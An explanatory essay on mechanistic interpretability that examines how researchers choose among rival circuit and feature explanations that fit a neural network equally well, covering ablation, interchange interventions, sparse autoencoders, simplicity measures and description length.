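# How interpretability researchers choose between mechanisms that fit a neural network equally well

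## How two mechanisms can fit a network equally well

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. The network's algorithm forms during training rather than being written by a person, and it is spread over millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct it by measuring and altering what happens inside the network. They hope to arrive at a mechanism claim, a statement of which algorithm the network runs and which of its parts carry it out.

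Researchers test claims about mechanisms by experiment, and often two or more incompatible claims tie, scoring equally on all the tests so far. Researchers then choose which claim to publish on other grounds, which may be a preference for small circuits, a preference for concepts that already have names, or one candidate's resemblance to a mechanism from another network. They seldom state these reasons. The choice can matter outside the field because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, points out that a circuit is of little use as documentation if a second competent analyst with the same tool would document an incompatible one.

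### Circuits and the experiments behind them

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, its activations, from what came before. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents in those numbers. It is often represented as a direction, and the more strongly the property is present, the further the activations lie along that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that features describe activations in isolation, and that explaining behaviour requires an account of how components combine information across layers.

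A mechanism can be described as a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a given behaviour. In a language model the parts are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of neurons that process the information at each position. Every part reads from a shared running total and adds its output to it, so an early part can influence any later one. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is still a standard test case, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and Mahale counts 32,491 possible connections. Any subset of those connections is a possible circuit, which gives 2^32,491 candidates, a number with nearly ten thousand digits.

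Researchers can test whether part of a network matters by ablating it, which means switching it off or replacing its activation, and seeing what changes. They usually test a circuit's faithfulness (how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour) by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing outputs. The replacement value can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the part's activation on another input, and the choice can change the conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model questions about capital cities and set 12 selected neurons to zero. The right answer's lead over the wrong one fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz gave the same 12 neurons their values from other capital questions, the lead hardly moved. The neurons carried a nearly constant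 signal that the answer depended on, and there was no sign that they stored facts about particular capitals, although the zeroing result alone might have suggested that they did.

A more demanding experiment is the interchange intervention, which swaps internal states between inputs and checks the result against a proposed algorithm. For example, researchers might claim that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and storing their sum in a certain group of neurons. To test this, they run the network on 2, 3 and 4, and separately on 5, 1 and 7, then copy that group's activations from the second run into the first. If the claim is right, the first run's output should change from 9 to 10, because the stored sum is now 6 and the last number is still 4. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts over many such swaps.

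### What equal evidence does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows why a tie is awkward. Write M₁ and M₂ for two rival mechanism claims and E for the results of all the tests. In its odds form the rule reads

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid E)}{P(M_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid M_1)}{P(E \mid M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

The odds after the evidence are on the left. The odds before it are on the far right and come from the priors. A prior is how likely someone thinks a claim is before seeing the evidence. The factor in between, the likelihood ratio, compares how strongly each claim predicted these results. When both claims predict the results equally well, the ratio is 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the odds unchanged, as *5.6 Updating odds* explains in the University of Dundee's course on forensic statistics.

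Suppose one researcher thinks, before any experiment, that the simpler of two claims is four times as likely to be true, and a colleague thinks the same of the more complex one. If both claims predict the results equally well, correct updating leaves each researcher's odds unchanged, and they disagree as much as before. More of the same testing doesn't help, because each test gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and a thousand of those multiply to 1. Hardly anyone in the field writes these odds down. But a researcher who always reports the smallest circuit that passes is acting as though that circuit were more likely to be right. Any preference that decides a tie therefore functions as a prior, even if the researcher doesn't think of it as one.

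### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, gives about the smallest possible example of two mechanisms that fit a network equally well. The input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either the path through A or the path through B is enough to produce it.

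There are four possible circuits: the empty circuit, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. We score a circuit by setting every node outside it to 0 and comparing the output with the intact network's. With B at 0, the output equals A, which equals X, so {A} makes no errors. The same reasoning applies to {B}. {A, B} also makes no errors, because no nodes are set to 0. Only the empty circuit fails, because its output is always 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1.

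With three perfect scores, the usual next step is minimality, the requirement that a circuit contain no part it could do without. This eliminates {A, B}, since either node can go without loss. What survives is {A} and {B}, each of which leaves out half of the mechanism. Minimality can't choose between those two, and neither can any other preference that treats the nodes alike: exchange the labels A and B and the network is exactly the same network. (Someone who claims only that A is *sufficient* has said nothing false. The trouble starts with the claim that A is how the network does it.)

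Forcing a node to a fixed value distinguishes circuits that otherwise fit equally well. When A is set to 1, the network outputs 1 for every input. The circuit {B} doesn't include A, so it still predicts that the output equals X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. The table gives the share of inputs on which each circuit's output differs from the network's.

| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 | A forced to 0 | B forced to 0 |
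|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 1 | 1 | p | p |
| {A} | 0 | 0 | 1 − p | p | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 − p | 0 | 0 | p |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the {A, B} row is all zeros. Forcing A to 1 is the same as copying A's value from a run on the input 1, so this is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can therefore separate candidates here that ordinary faithfulness cannot.

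As the two columns on the right show, ablating A by forcing it to 0 doesn't change the intact network's output, because B carries the signal. The same is true of ablating B. A researcher who ablated nodes one at a time and looked for changes in behaviour would conclude that neither matters. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods relying on counterfactual interventions will systematically miss causes that come in such pairs. Ablation is informative only if the researcher also compares the result with what should happen under each candidate mechanism. If the circuit were {A}, the output would drop to 0 along with A, and it doesn't.

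More generally, as long as some candidate fits every experiment exactly, adding experiments can only shrink the set of candidates that fit perfectly. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions that in this example, one knew which nodes to force. In a large network, a redundant pathway may be active on only some inputs, and finding the experiments that would expose it is an open problem.

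### Counting every explanation of a small network

The two-pathway network was designed to produce a tie. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked how often ties arise in networks that have learned their task from data. They borrowed the concept of identifiability from statistics, meaning whether the evidence and the criteria in use single out one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

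They trained small MLPs on Boolean functions, mainly XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations that consisted of a sequence of logic gates and the place in the network where each gate sits. They searched in both of the directions that interpretability researchers use.

One approach is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. A circuit is perfect if it reproduces the network's behaviour without error, and an interpretation is valid if it matches neurons to logic gates consistently across inputs. One small XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, which gives about 45,500 complete explanations.

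Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that implements it, with IIA as the test. XOR can be built from gates in several ways, for instance as "either input, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 minimal mappings onto the network with perfect IIA. Interchange interventions immediately resolved the two-pathway example, but here they did not narrow the mappings down to one.

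Méloux and colleagues found more perfect circuits in wider networks. They found fewer when they trained one network on several functions at once, perhaps because parts that serve many tasks leave less room for alternatives, but still more than one. Multiple circuits also remained after longer training and with noisy data. They found the same problem beyond logic gates, counting 3,209 circuits in part of a network that classifies images of handwritten digits.

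I would not read these totals as counts of radically different theories, if only because some explanations may differ in bookkeeping alone.

A neuron that is high only when both of its inputs are 1 computes AND if "high" means 1, and NAND if "high" means 0 and the next gate is adjusted to match. But the 85 circuits also differ in which parts of the network they include, and relabelling can't account for that difference.

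### The same trouble in language models

Different mechanisms can also fit a larger network equally well. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 on a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched for a set of connections that does the task with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The searches returned sets of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both of which get every example right. The sets share 96 connections, 4.1% of the connections found in either set. As the researchers collected twenty such sets, the part common to all of them kept shrinking.

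Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms operate side by side when the model runs normally, but their own figures leave some room for doubt. Removing either set of connections from the full model drops accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. Yet a model without the 1,158 connections still has all but 96 of the other set's 1,289. If those were a second working pathway, like B in the toy example, one might expect the model to keep working. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or a set that works in isolation doesn't work alongside the rest of the network. Passing the faithfulness test doesn't by itself show that the intact network uses a set.

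Yavuz's study of individual neurons was exhaustive, like that of Méloux and colleagues, but covered a much smaller set of possibilities. It used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. Copying the values of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone usually changed the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where copying the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. This happened mostly when the model's initial confidence was low (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 when it was high). Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing some of the data, so this pattern is only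 a lead to follow up.

But different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a simple copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different. But connections found only with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all models except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare-word and common-word inputs did not harm performance. The circuits apparently differed because the extraction method selected among interchangeable connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests did detect two mechanisms in those models.

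Mahale tested the same objection on a set of GPT-2 circuits and got the opposite result, with agreement between the circuits' functional behaviour barely above chance. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Makou and colleagues held the extraction method fixed and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method and used another task. A tie therefore requires two claims that disagree about something the network does, not just two different diagrams.

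### Ties that an experiment could end, and ties that none could

Philosophers of science have studied this problem for longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes between theories that current evidence cannot separate and theories that no possible evidence could separate. Its classic example of the second kind is a pair of Newtonian theories that predict the same observations, one with the whole universe at rest and the other with it moving at a constant velocity.

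The two-pathway tie is temporary, because it ends when someone forces A to 1. Many apparent ties in the literature could be temporary too, since researchers can read and overwrite any activation in a network whose weights they have. But the AND and NAND readings of a single neuron would stay tied, because they predict the same activations under every intervention as long as the rest of the interpretation changes to match. Lasting ties can also come from the choice of how much detail to include. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simplified causal model of a circuit and notes that it is never unique, because one can always choose a coarser or finer set of variables. The most detailed interpretation is the circuit itself, which fits perfectly but is useless as an interpretation.

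Permanent ties of this sort seem less worrying. If two descriptions agree about every intervention, acting on either leads to the same results, and they differ only in wording. Newton's drifting universe is similar, since we can drop the claim about absolute speed without losing anything testable. But in a temporary tie, one claim is wrong, and the error will show up sooner or later on some input nobody has tried.

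There are also rival explanations that nobody has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Stuart Mill on the many hypotheses that our minds are unfitted to conceive. In interpretability, rivals are more often missed because nobody has looked for them. A standard search stops after finding one circuit, and Chen and colleagues found a second only because they penalised the search for returning the first.

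### Where a preference gets in

W. V. O. Quine held that when experience leaves a choice open, people decide by virtues he considered pragmatic, such as simplicity and familiarity. Interpretability researchers do much the same, though the preference is often built into their methods before anyone consciously applies it.

The number of mechanisms found to fit a network depends partly on which candidates researchers consider. Méloux and colleagues' 159 mappings came from two algorithms. A third might have added more, and a researcher who had considered only one would not have discovered that another also fit. Yavuz's subsets all come from 12 neurons that a ranking had already selected. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating any such restriction as an assumption, because leaving a mechanism off the list is not evidence against it.

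Scoring also affects which mechanisms appear to fit. Chen and colleagues note that some benchmarks reward the smallest circuit that still performs well, and others reward a match with a single predefined answer, so returning several circuits would not improve a method's score. Less visible choices, such as how to run the circuit, also matter. Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the connections that the search had selected with keeping every outgoing connection of any part that the search had touched. Keeping the extra connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

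Mahale measured how much such decisions affect the conclusion by running 15,840 combinations of settings, each taken from published code, on GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. A fixed rule then turned each resulting circuit into a plain statement of where the behaviour sits and how spread out it is. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 41.1% placed the behaviour in the early layers, widely distributed, and 28.5% placed it in the late layers, in a sparse circuit. Two analyses picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered that to 59.4%, while fixing any other single setting lowered it by at most about three percentage points. The study covered only one model and one task, and one metric supplied over half of the surviving circuits, which may have skewed the result. Still, the circuits were not just noise, since disagreement among circuits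 of equal size was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random ones.

A researcher then has to describe the circuit in words, and vaguer descriptions produce more agreement. When Mahale left circuit size out of the description and gave layers only as early, middle or late, disagreement fell from 73.2% to 57.3% with the circuits unchanged. Similarly, a researcher may label a component "the part that finds the repeated name" when another label might fit its activations just as well.

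### What it would take to validate a preference

These preferences may still be sound, since small circuits might be the true ones more often than not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says only that the biases used to choose between equally good explanations are "rarely validated", and it is fairly clear what validating them would involve.

Testing whether a preference picks the true mechanism requires knowing the right answer. In practice, this calls for a planted mechanism, which is a circuit, feature or behaviour that researchers put into a network or dataset on purpose. Several candidates, including the true one, must also pass the tests, because if only one passes, the preference has nothing to decide. Over many such cases, the preference must then pick the true candidate more often than chance would. If k candidates survive in a given network and one of them is true, a blind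 pick is right with probability 1/k. Over a collection of networks, the preference must therefore make more correct picks than the sum of these probabilities.

Three circuits pass in the two-pathway network, so a random pick finds {A, B} one time in three. A preference for the smallest circuit never finds it, so it does worse than chance on networks built like that one. If exactly one of the 85 circuits in the XOR network were the true one, a random pick would find it about 1.2% of the time. A preference that was right 10% of the time would do much better than that but would still usually be wrong. Beating chance shows that a preference carries information, but whether to rely on it in a single case depends on how often it is right.

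The planted mechanisms also have to resemble what training produces. Mechanisms built by hand tend to be tidy, so a preference for tidy mechanisms will pick the right ones in these tests, whether or not it would do so in networks that learned their own.

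## The case for the simplest or sparsest mechanism

When several mechanisms fit a network equally well, researchers usually report the simplest. They have serious arguments for this, some from philosophy and some from a theory of how networks store information. But researchers can measure simplicity in more than one way, and which mechanism is simplest can depend on the measure.

### Three measures of simplicity

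Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish parsimony, conciseness and complexity. Parsimony is the number of parts an explanation mentions. Conciseness is the explanation's description length, the number of bits needed to write it down for a reader with given background knowledge. Complexity, in Kolmogorov's sense, is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation.

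Which mechanism is simplest can depend on how simplicity is measured. Suppose two researchers study a network that adds numbers on a 113-hour clock. One claims that it has memorised a table of answers, and the other that it turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and turns the result back into a number. The table is a single part, but it has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each, or roughly 87,000 bits in all. The angle account has three parts and fits in a few lines. The table is therefore simpler by number of parts, but it takes far more bits to write out. The shortest programs for the two are about equally long, because a couple of lines of code can print the whole table.

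Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that counting parts is crude, since an intricate part counts the same as a trivial one. Program length has a different drawback, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case.

### Small circuits

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-known circuit in a language model by studying how GPT-2 small does the Mary-and-John task (*Interpretability in the Wild*). The circuit has 26 attention heads and on its own produces 87% of the full model's lead for the right name over the wrong one. They also required the circuit to be minimal, arguing in a single sentence that one with unnecessary components would be "overly complex".

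The test itself is subtler than that. Write F(C) for the average margin of circuit C. For every head v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other heads for which

$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right|$$

is large. In words, v has to matter after the right other heads have gone. Both nodes of the two-pathway network pass, because each becomes essential once the other is missing. Wang and colleagues paired this with completeness, which requires the circuit and the full network to keep matching when the same parts are ablated in both. The circuit {A} fails that test: without A the circuit is empty, but the network still works through B. Together the two criteria select {A, B}, which the usual version of minimality throws out.

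The criteria were harder to apply on GPT-2. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the margin fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of the full model's margin of 3.56, while the larger, published circuit was off by 0.46. Judged on faithfulness and size alone, the smaller circuit was better. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger one because the smaller did worse when they ablated random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets to ablate, both circuits diverged badly from the model, the published one by up to 3.09.

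Automated methods apply the preference more bluntly. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output and tries to delete each connection in turn. Let G be the full network, H the circuit so far and H′ the circuit without the connection under test. ACDC deletes the connection for good if

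$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where D_KL measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the network's. The threshold τ sets the price of a connection, and a higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues tried a range of values and did not argue for any one of them. The choice affects the mechanism as well as its size. Some heads in the Mary-and-John circuit push *against* the right answer, and ACDC recovered them only when τ was very small.

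With zero as the replacement value, ACDC would delete whichever node of the two-pathway network it tried first and keep the other. Which node it kept would therefore depend on the search order, and Conmy and colleagues report one real case in which the order changed their results.

They prefer fewer connections because a small circuit that still matches the network is less likely to contain parts that play no role. That is a good reason to delete idle parts, but it doesn't justify deleting B, which is active whenever the network outputs 1. ACDC did well on another task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already identified by hand. The preference for fewer connections persists in ACDC's successors. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove connections and counts smaller circuits among its gains.

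How small a circuit looks also depends on what one counts. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small. If each head counts separately at each position in the text, the circuit is 1.1% of the total. Conmy and colleagues represent the same circuit as 1,041 connections, about 3% of the total.

### Superposition and the sparsity penalty

For features, a theory supports the preference for simplicity. Single neurons are often poor units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

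Overlap causes errors, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks still learn overlapping directions when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, suppose a network represents three features with two neurons, using directions 120 degrees apart. It computes each feature's value by measuring how far the activations lie along that feature's direction, counting negative values as zero. If one feature is present at strength 1, its value is 1 and the other two are −½, which become zero, so all three are correct. If two features are present at strength 1, each gets a value of ½, which is wrong. When each feature appears independently on 5% of inputs, two or more coincide on only 0.7% of inputs, compared with half of inputs when each appears on 50%.

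*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a larger version, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, in which superposition increases as the features become rarer. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate regime in which the network drops some features even though directions overlap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler model that researchers train to undo superposition. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

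$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here dᵢ is the direction of entry i, fᵢ ≥ 0 is how strongly that entry is active, and b is a constant offset. Training minimises the loss 𝓛. Its first term is the reconstruction error, and its second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which the researcher chooses. Researchers usually want to reduce L0, the average number of active entries per input. But L0 changes in whole steps, so standard training can't minimise it directly, and they penalise the total activation instead. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries.

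The penalty has two justifications beyond taste. When a dictionary has more entries than there are neurons, infinitely many combinations of entries can usually produce the same activations, and researchers can recover the original combination only if most entries are inactive. Bricken and colleagues also appeal to a long-standing hypothesis that many natural variables are sparse. For example, most sentences have nothing to do with chemistry and most photographs contain no bicycle, so a code with only a few entries active at a time suits this kind of data.

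This supports looking for sparse features, but it doesn't show that the sparsest dictionary holds the features that the network uses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls the training objective "only a substitute" for finding meaningful features. Some properties also aren't sparse. Every sentence has a length, for example, whereas few mention bicycles. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* argues that an SAE succeeds only to the extent that the data match the assumptions in its architecture.

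### Why the simpler mechanism might be the true one

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the most direct case that simplicity is a guide to truth. They distinguish explanatory *values*, the qualities researchers look for in an explanation, from explanatory *virtues*, the qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. They argue that researchers' values should match the virtues. They think current practice falls short because the usual SAE method counts active entries, a form of parsimony, when conciseness would be a better measure.

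Their framework collects virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. For choosing between explanations they give most weight to simplicity, to success on new data and to being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score

$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data and k(E) is its complexity. When two explanations give the data equal probability, only k is left to separate them. With k in bits and logarithms to base 2, ranking explanations by this score amounts to setting prior odds of

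$$\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} = 2^{\,k(M_2) - k(M_1)}$$

An explanation that is one bit shorter starts out twice as likely, and one that is ten bits shorter starts out 1,024 times as likely. Prior assumptions this strong need justification.

To argue that simpler explanations are more often right, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely largely on philosophers such as Richard Swinburne, and on examples. Conspiracy theories connect many facts, but only by adding one hidden arrangement after another. A simpler system with the sun at the centre replaced Ptolemy's epicycles. (The system they describe, with elliptical orbits, is Kepler's. Copernicus kept circles and had epicycles of his own.) They also point out that a complete record of a network's computation explains almost nothing. This shows that people need simplicity to understand a network, but not that the simpler of two accounts is more often right.

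There is also a mathematical reason to favour short explanations. Infinitely many explanations are possible and their probabilities must add up to 1, so beyond some length every explanation must be very improbable. But this constrains probabilities only as length grows without limit, so a consistent prior can still rank a particular 300-bit explanation above a particular 200-bit one.

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober made a more precise argument in 1994, about prediction. Data contain noise, and a flexible model will fit some of the noise along with the pattern, which makes its predictions worse. Building on a theorem of the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, they estimated how well a fitted model will predict new data as

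$$\log L - k$$

where L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data it has seen, and k is now its number of adjustable parameters. If two models fit equally well, the one with fewer parameters should predict better. This speaks directly to ties, and it doesn't assume that the world is simple.

This argument carries over to neural networks only in part. Noise is much less of a problem because researchers can observe a network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A circuit can still overfit the prompts used to find it, but log L grows in magnitude with the amount of data while k stays fixed, so the penalty matters less as researchers add prompts, which are easy to produce. The penalty also applies to the freedom a researcher had in fitting, not to the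 size of the result. ACDC, for example, can switch about 32,000 connections on or off whether it ends up keeping 68 or 1,000. And a model can predict well without describing the true mechanism, as {A} does on ordinary inputs to the two-pathway network.

### Sixty-four objects or sixteen parts

A small example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose a network's inputs are objects with one of 8 shapes and one of 8 colours, and all 64 combinations are equally common. One dictionary has 64 entries, one for each whole object, such as "red star". Another has 8 entries for shapes and 8 for colours. Both reconstruct the network's activations exactly.

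| Measure | 64 whole objects | 16 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Active entries per object (L0) | 1 | 2 |
| Dictionary size | 64 | 16 |
| Bits to name the active entries, if any entry may be active | 6 | 8 |
| Bits to name them, given one shape and one colour | 6 | 6 |

A dictionary of whole objects has a lower L0 but needs more entries than a dictionary of parts. The penalty that SAEs actually use is also lower for whole objects. If the shape and colour directions are perpendicular and have length 1, two active parts give a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single whole-object entry gives √2, or about 1.41.

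The bottom two rows differ because their codes rest on different assumptions. Naming one of 16 entries takes 4 bits, so naming two takes 8. But if sender and receiver both know that every object has exactly one shape and one colour, each choice is among 8 options and takes 3 bits, for a total of 6. Describing an object by its parts then takes as many bits as naming it whole, and the parts are preferred because their dictionary is smaller.

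None of these counts shows which dictionary matches the network. The 16 parts describe the mechanism better if later layers use colour separately from shape, and the 64 objects describe it better if later layers respond only to particular combinations.

### Replacing sparsity with description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing SAEs by description length instead of sparsity. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, who receives the dictionary once and then the active entries for each input. Among SAEs that reconstruct the activations about equally well, the best is the one with the shortest total message. For large datasets the cost of the dictionary becomes negligible, and the cost per input is at most about

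$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where D is the number of entries in the dictionary and B is the number of bits needed to record how strongly an entry is active. Sparsity lowers L0 but usually requires a larger D, so the shortest message tends to lie between the extremes.

For a published GPT-2 dictionary with L0 = 65, D = 25,000 and B = 7, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the sparse extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Their formula gives about 2,006, because it adds B and log₂ D where the reported figure multiplies them. The published dictionary still takes fewer bits than the sparse extreme, but the difference is much smaller than reported.

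L0 and description length can also favour different dictionaries in cases of feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries divide one feature into many narrow ones. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary could have one entry for each, or three entries for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-entry version always has the lower L0, but it has the shorter description only if A and B occur together often enough. If A and B are independent, splitting lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the description from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, splitting shortens the description to 0.685 bits.

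Hierarchies work in a similar way. All birds are animals, so an SAE can save an active entry by using one entry for birds and another for all *other* animals. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes this effect, called absorption, where the general entry switches off whenever the specific one applies. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that it always takes fewer bits to send whether something is an animal and then, only if it is, whether it is a bird. Sparsity alone would never favour this two-step code, because a bird would need two active entries instead of one.

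They also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Entries in the densest SAE looked like small fragments, those in the sparsest looked like entire digits, and those in the one with the shortest description looked like pen strokes. Nobody knows the "true" features of handwritten digits, so the result shows only that choosing by description length gave features that match intuition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) offers firmer evidence from synthetic data with a known number of features, where a measure of total information identified dictionaries of the correct size.

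Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a reader be able to understand each entry separately and then add up the meanings. This rules out some shorter codes, so even they select for readability as well as simplicity.

### Does description length leave only one answer?

Ayonrinde made a further claim in *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* (2024), that description length can break ties that sparsity leaves open. Suppose a dictionary contains directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − αf₁. Then

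$$f_1 + f_2 = (1 + \alpha)\,f_1 + f_3$$

The two sides describe the same activations with the same error, and each uses two entries, so researchers can't use L0 to choose between them, even though f₂ and f₃ may have quite different labels. With α = 3, f₁ has strength 4 on the right-hand side. If f₁ is usually active at a strength near 1, a value of 4 is rarer and takes more bits to send, so the left-hand side has the shorter description length.

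Ayonrinde found an approximate case in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model. One decomposition had labels about symbols, and the other included a label about expressing inability. But α was only 0.01, which would make f₂ and f₃ almost the same direction. The example may be better evidence of unreliable labels than of rival decompositions, and strengths of 1 and 1.01 would have almost the same description length.

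*Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* claims only that description length "generally provides uniqueness". Description length doesn't distinguish {A} from {B} in the two-pathway network, for example. The paper also takes the dictionary as given, although Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, note that separate training runs produce different features. Even when a single explanation is shortest, it could be wrong.

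### Simple in which language?

An older objection to every measure of length is that a description's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a single word for "red star" and none for "red", whole objects are easier to describe than colours. The shapes and colours example had a mild version of this problem, since the parts took 8 bits in one code and 6 in another.

The standard reply is the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x in a general-purpose programming language U, and let V be another such language. Then there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

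$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in the language U. Any V program runs in U when placed after this interpreter, so the shortest U program for a given output is at most as long as the shortest V program plus the interpreter. The same argument works in reverse, so the two lengths differ by at most c, the length of the longer interpreter. This fixed difference hardly matters for very long descriptions.

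Two languages are certain to rank two mechanisms the same way only if the mechanisms' complexities differ by more than 2c, and c can be large. If the interpreters take 10,000 bits, the difference must exceed 20,000 bits. Listing a connection in GPT-2 small takes about 15 bits, so a circuit with a hundred extra connections is only about 1,500 bits longer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that two languages will agree on the ranking when the difference is that small. For any single mechanism, someone can also design a language that describes it in one bit.

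The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so a researcher who prefers the shortest description also needs a reason for choosing that language. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define description length relative to background knowledge, which makes this dependence explicit but leaves open what background knowledge to assume.

### How much evidence it takes to give up a simple explanation

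People rely heavily on simplicity when choosing between explanations, whether or not it is a good guide. In four experiments published in 2007 in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo had participants choose between explanations for an alien's two symptoms: one disease that could cause both, or two diseases that each caused one. When nothing else distinguished the explanations, people preferred the single disease.

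Lombrozo then set simplicity against probability. Suppose the single disease affects 1 alien in 1,000, while each of the other two independently affects 1 in 10. Then 1 alien in 100 has both of the other two, which makes the two-disease explanation ten times as likely. Lombrozo found that people did respond to such information, but they chose the complex explanation only when the evidence for it was disproportionately strong. They behaved as if the simple explanation had a higher prior probability. Some who chose a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its disease was.

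In the last experiment, people could overcome their preference for the simpler explanation because the probabilities unambiguously favored the complex one. Interpretability researchers rarely have such probabilities. For example, a researcher deciding whether a network uses one pathway or two has no data on how often trained networks contain each.

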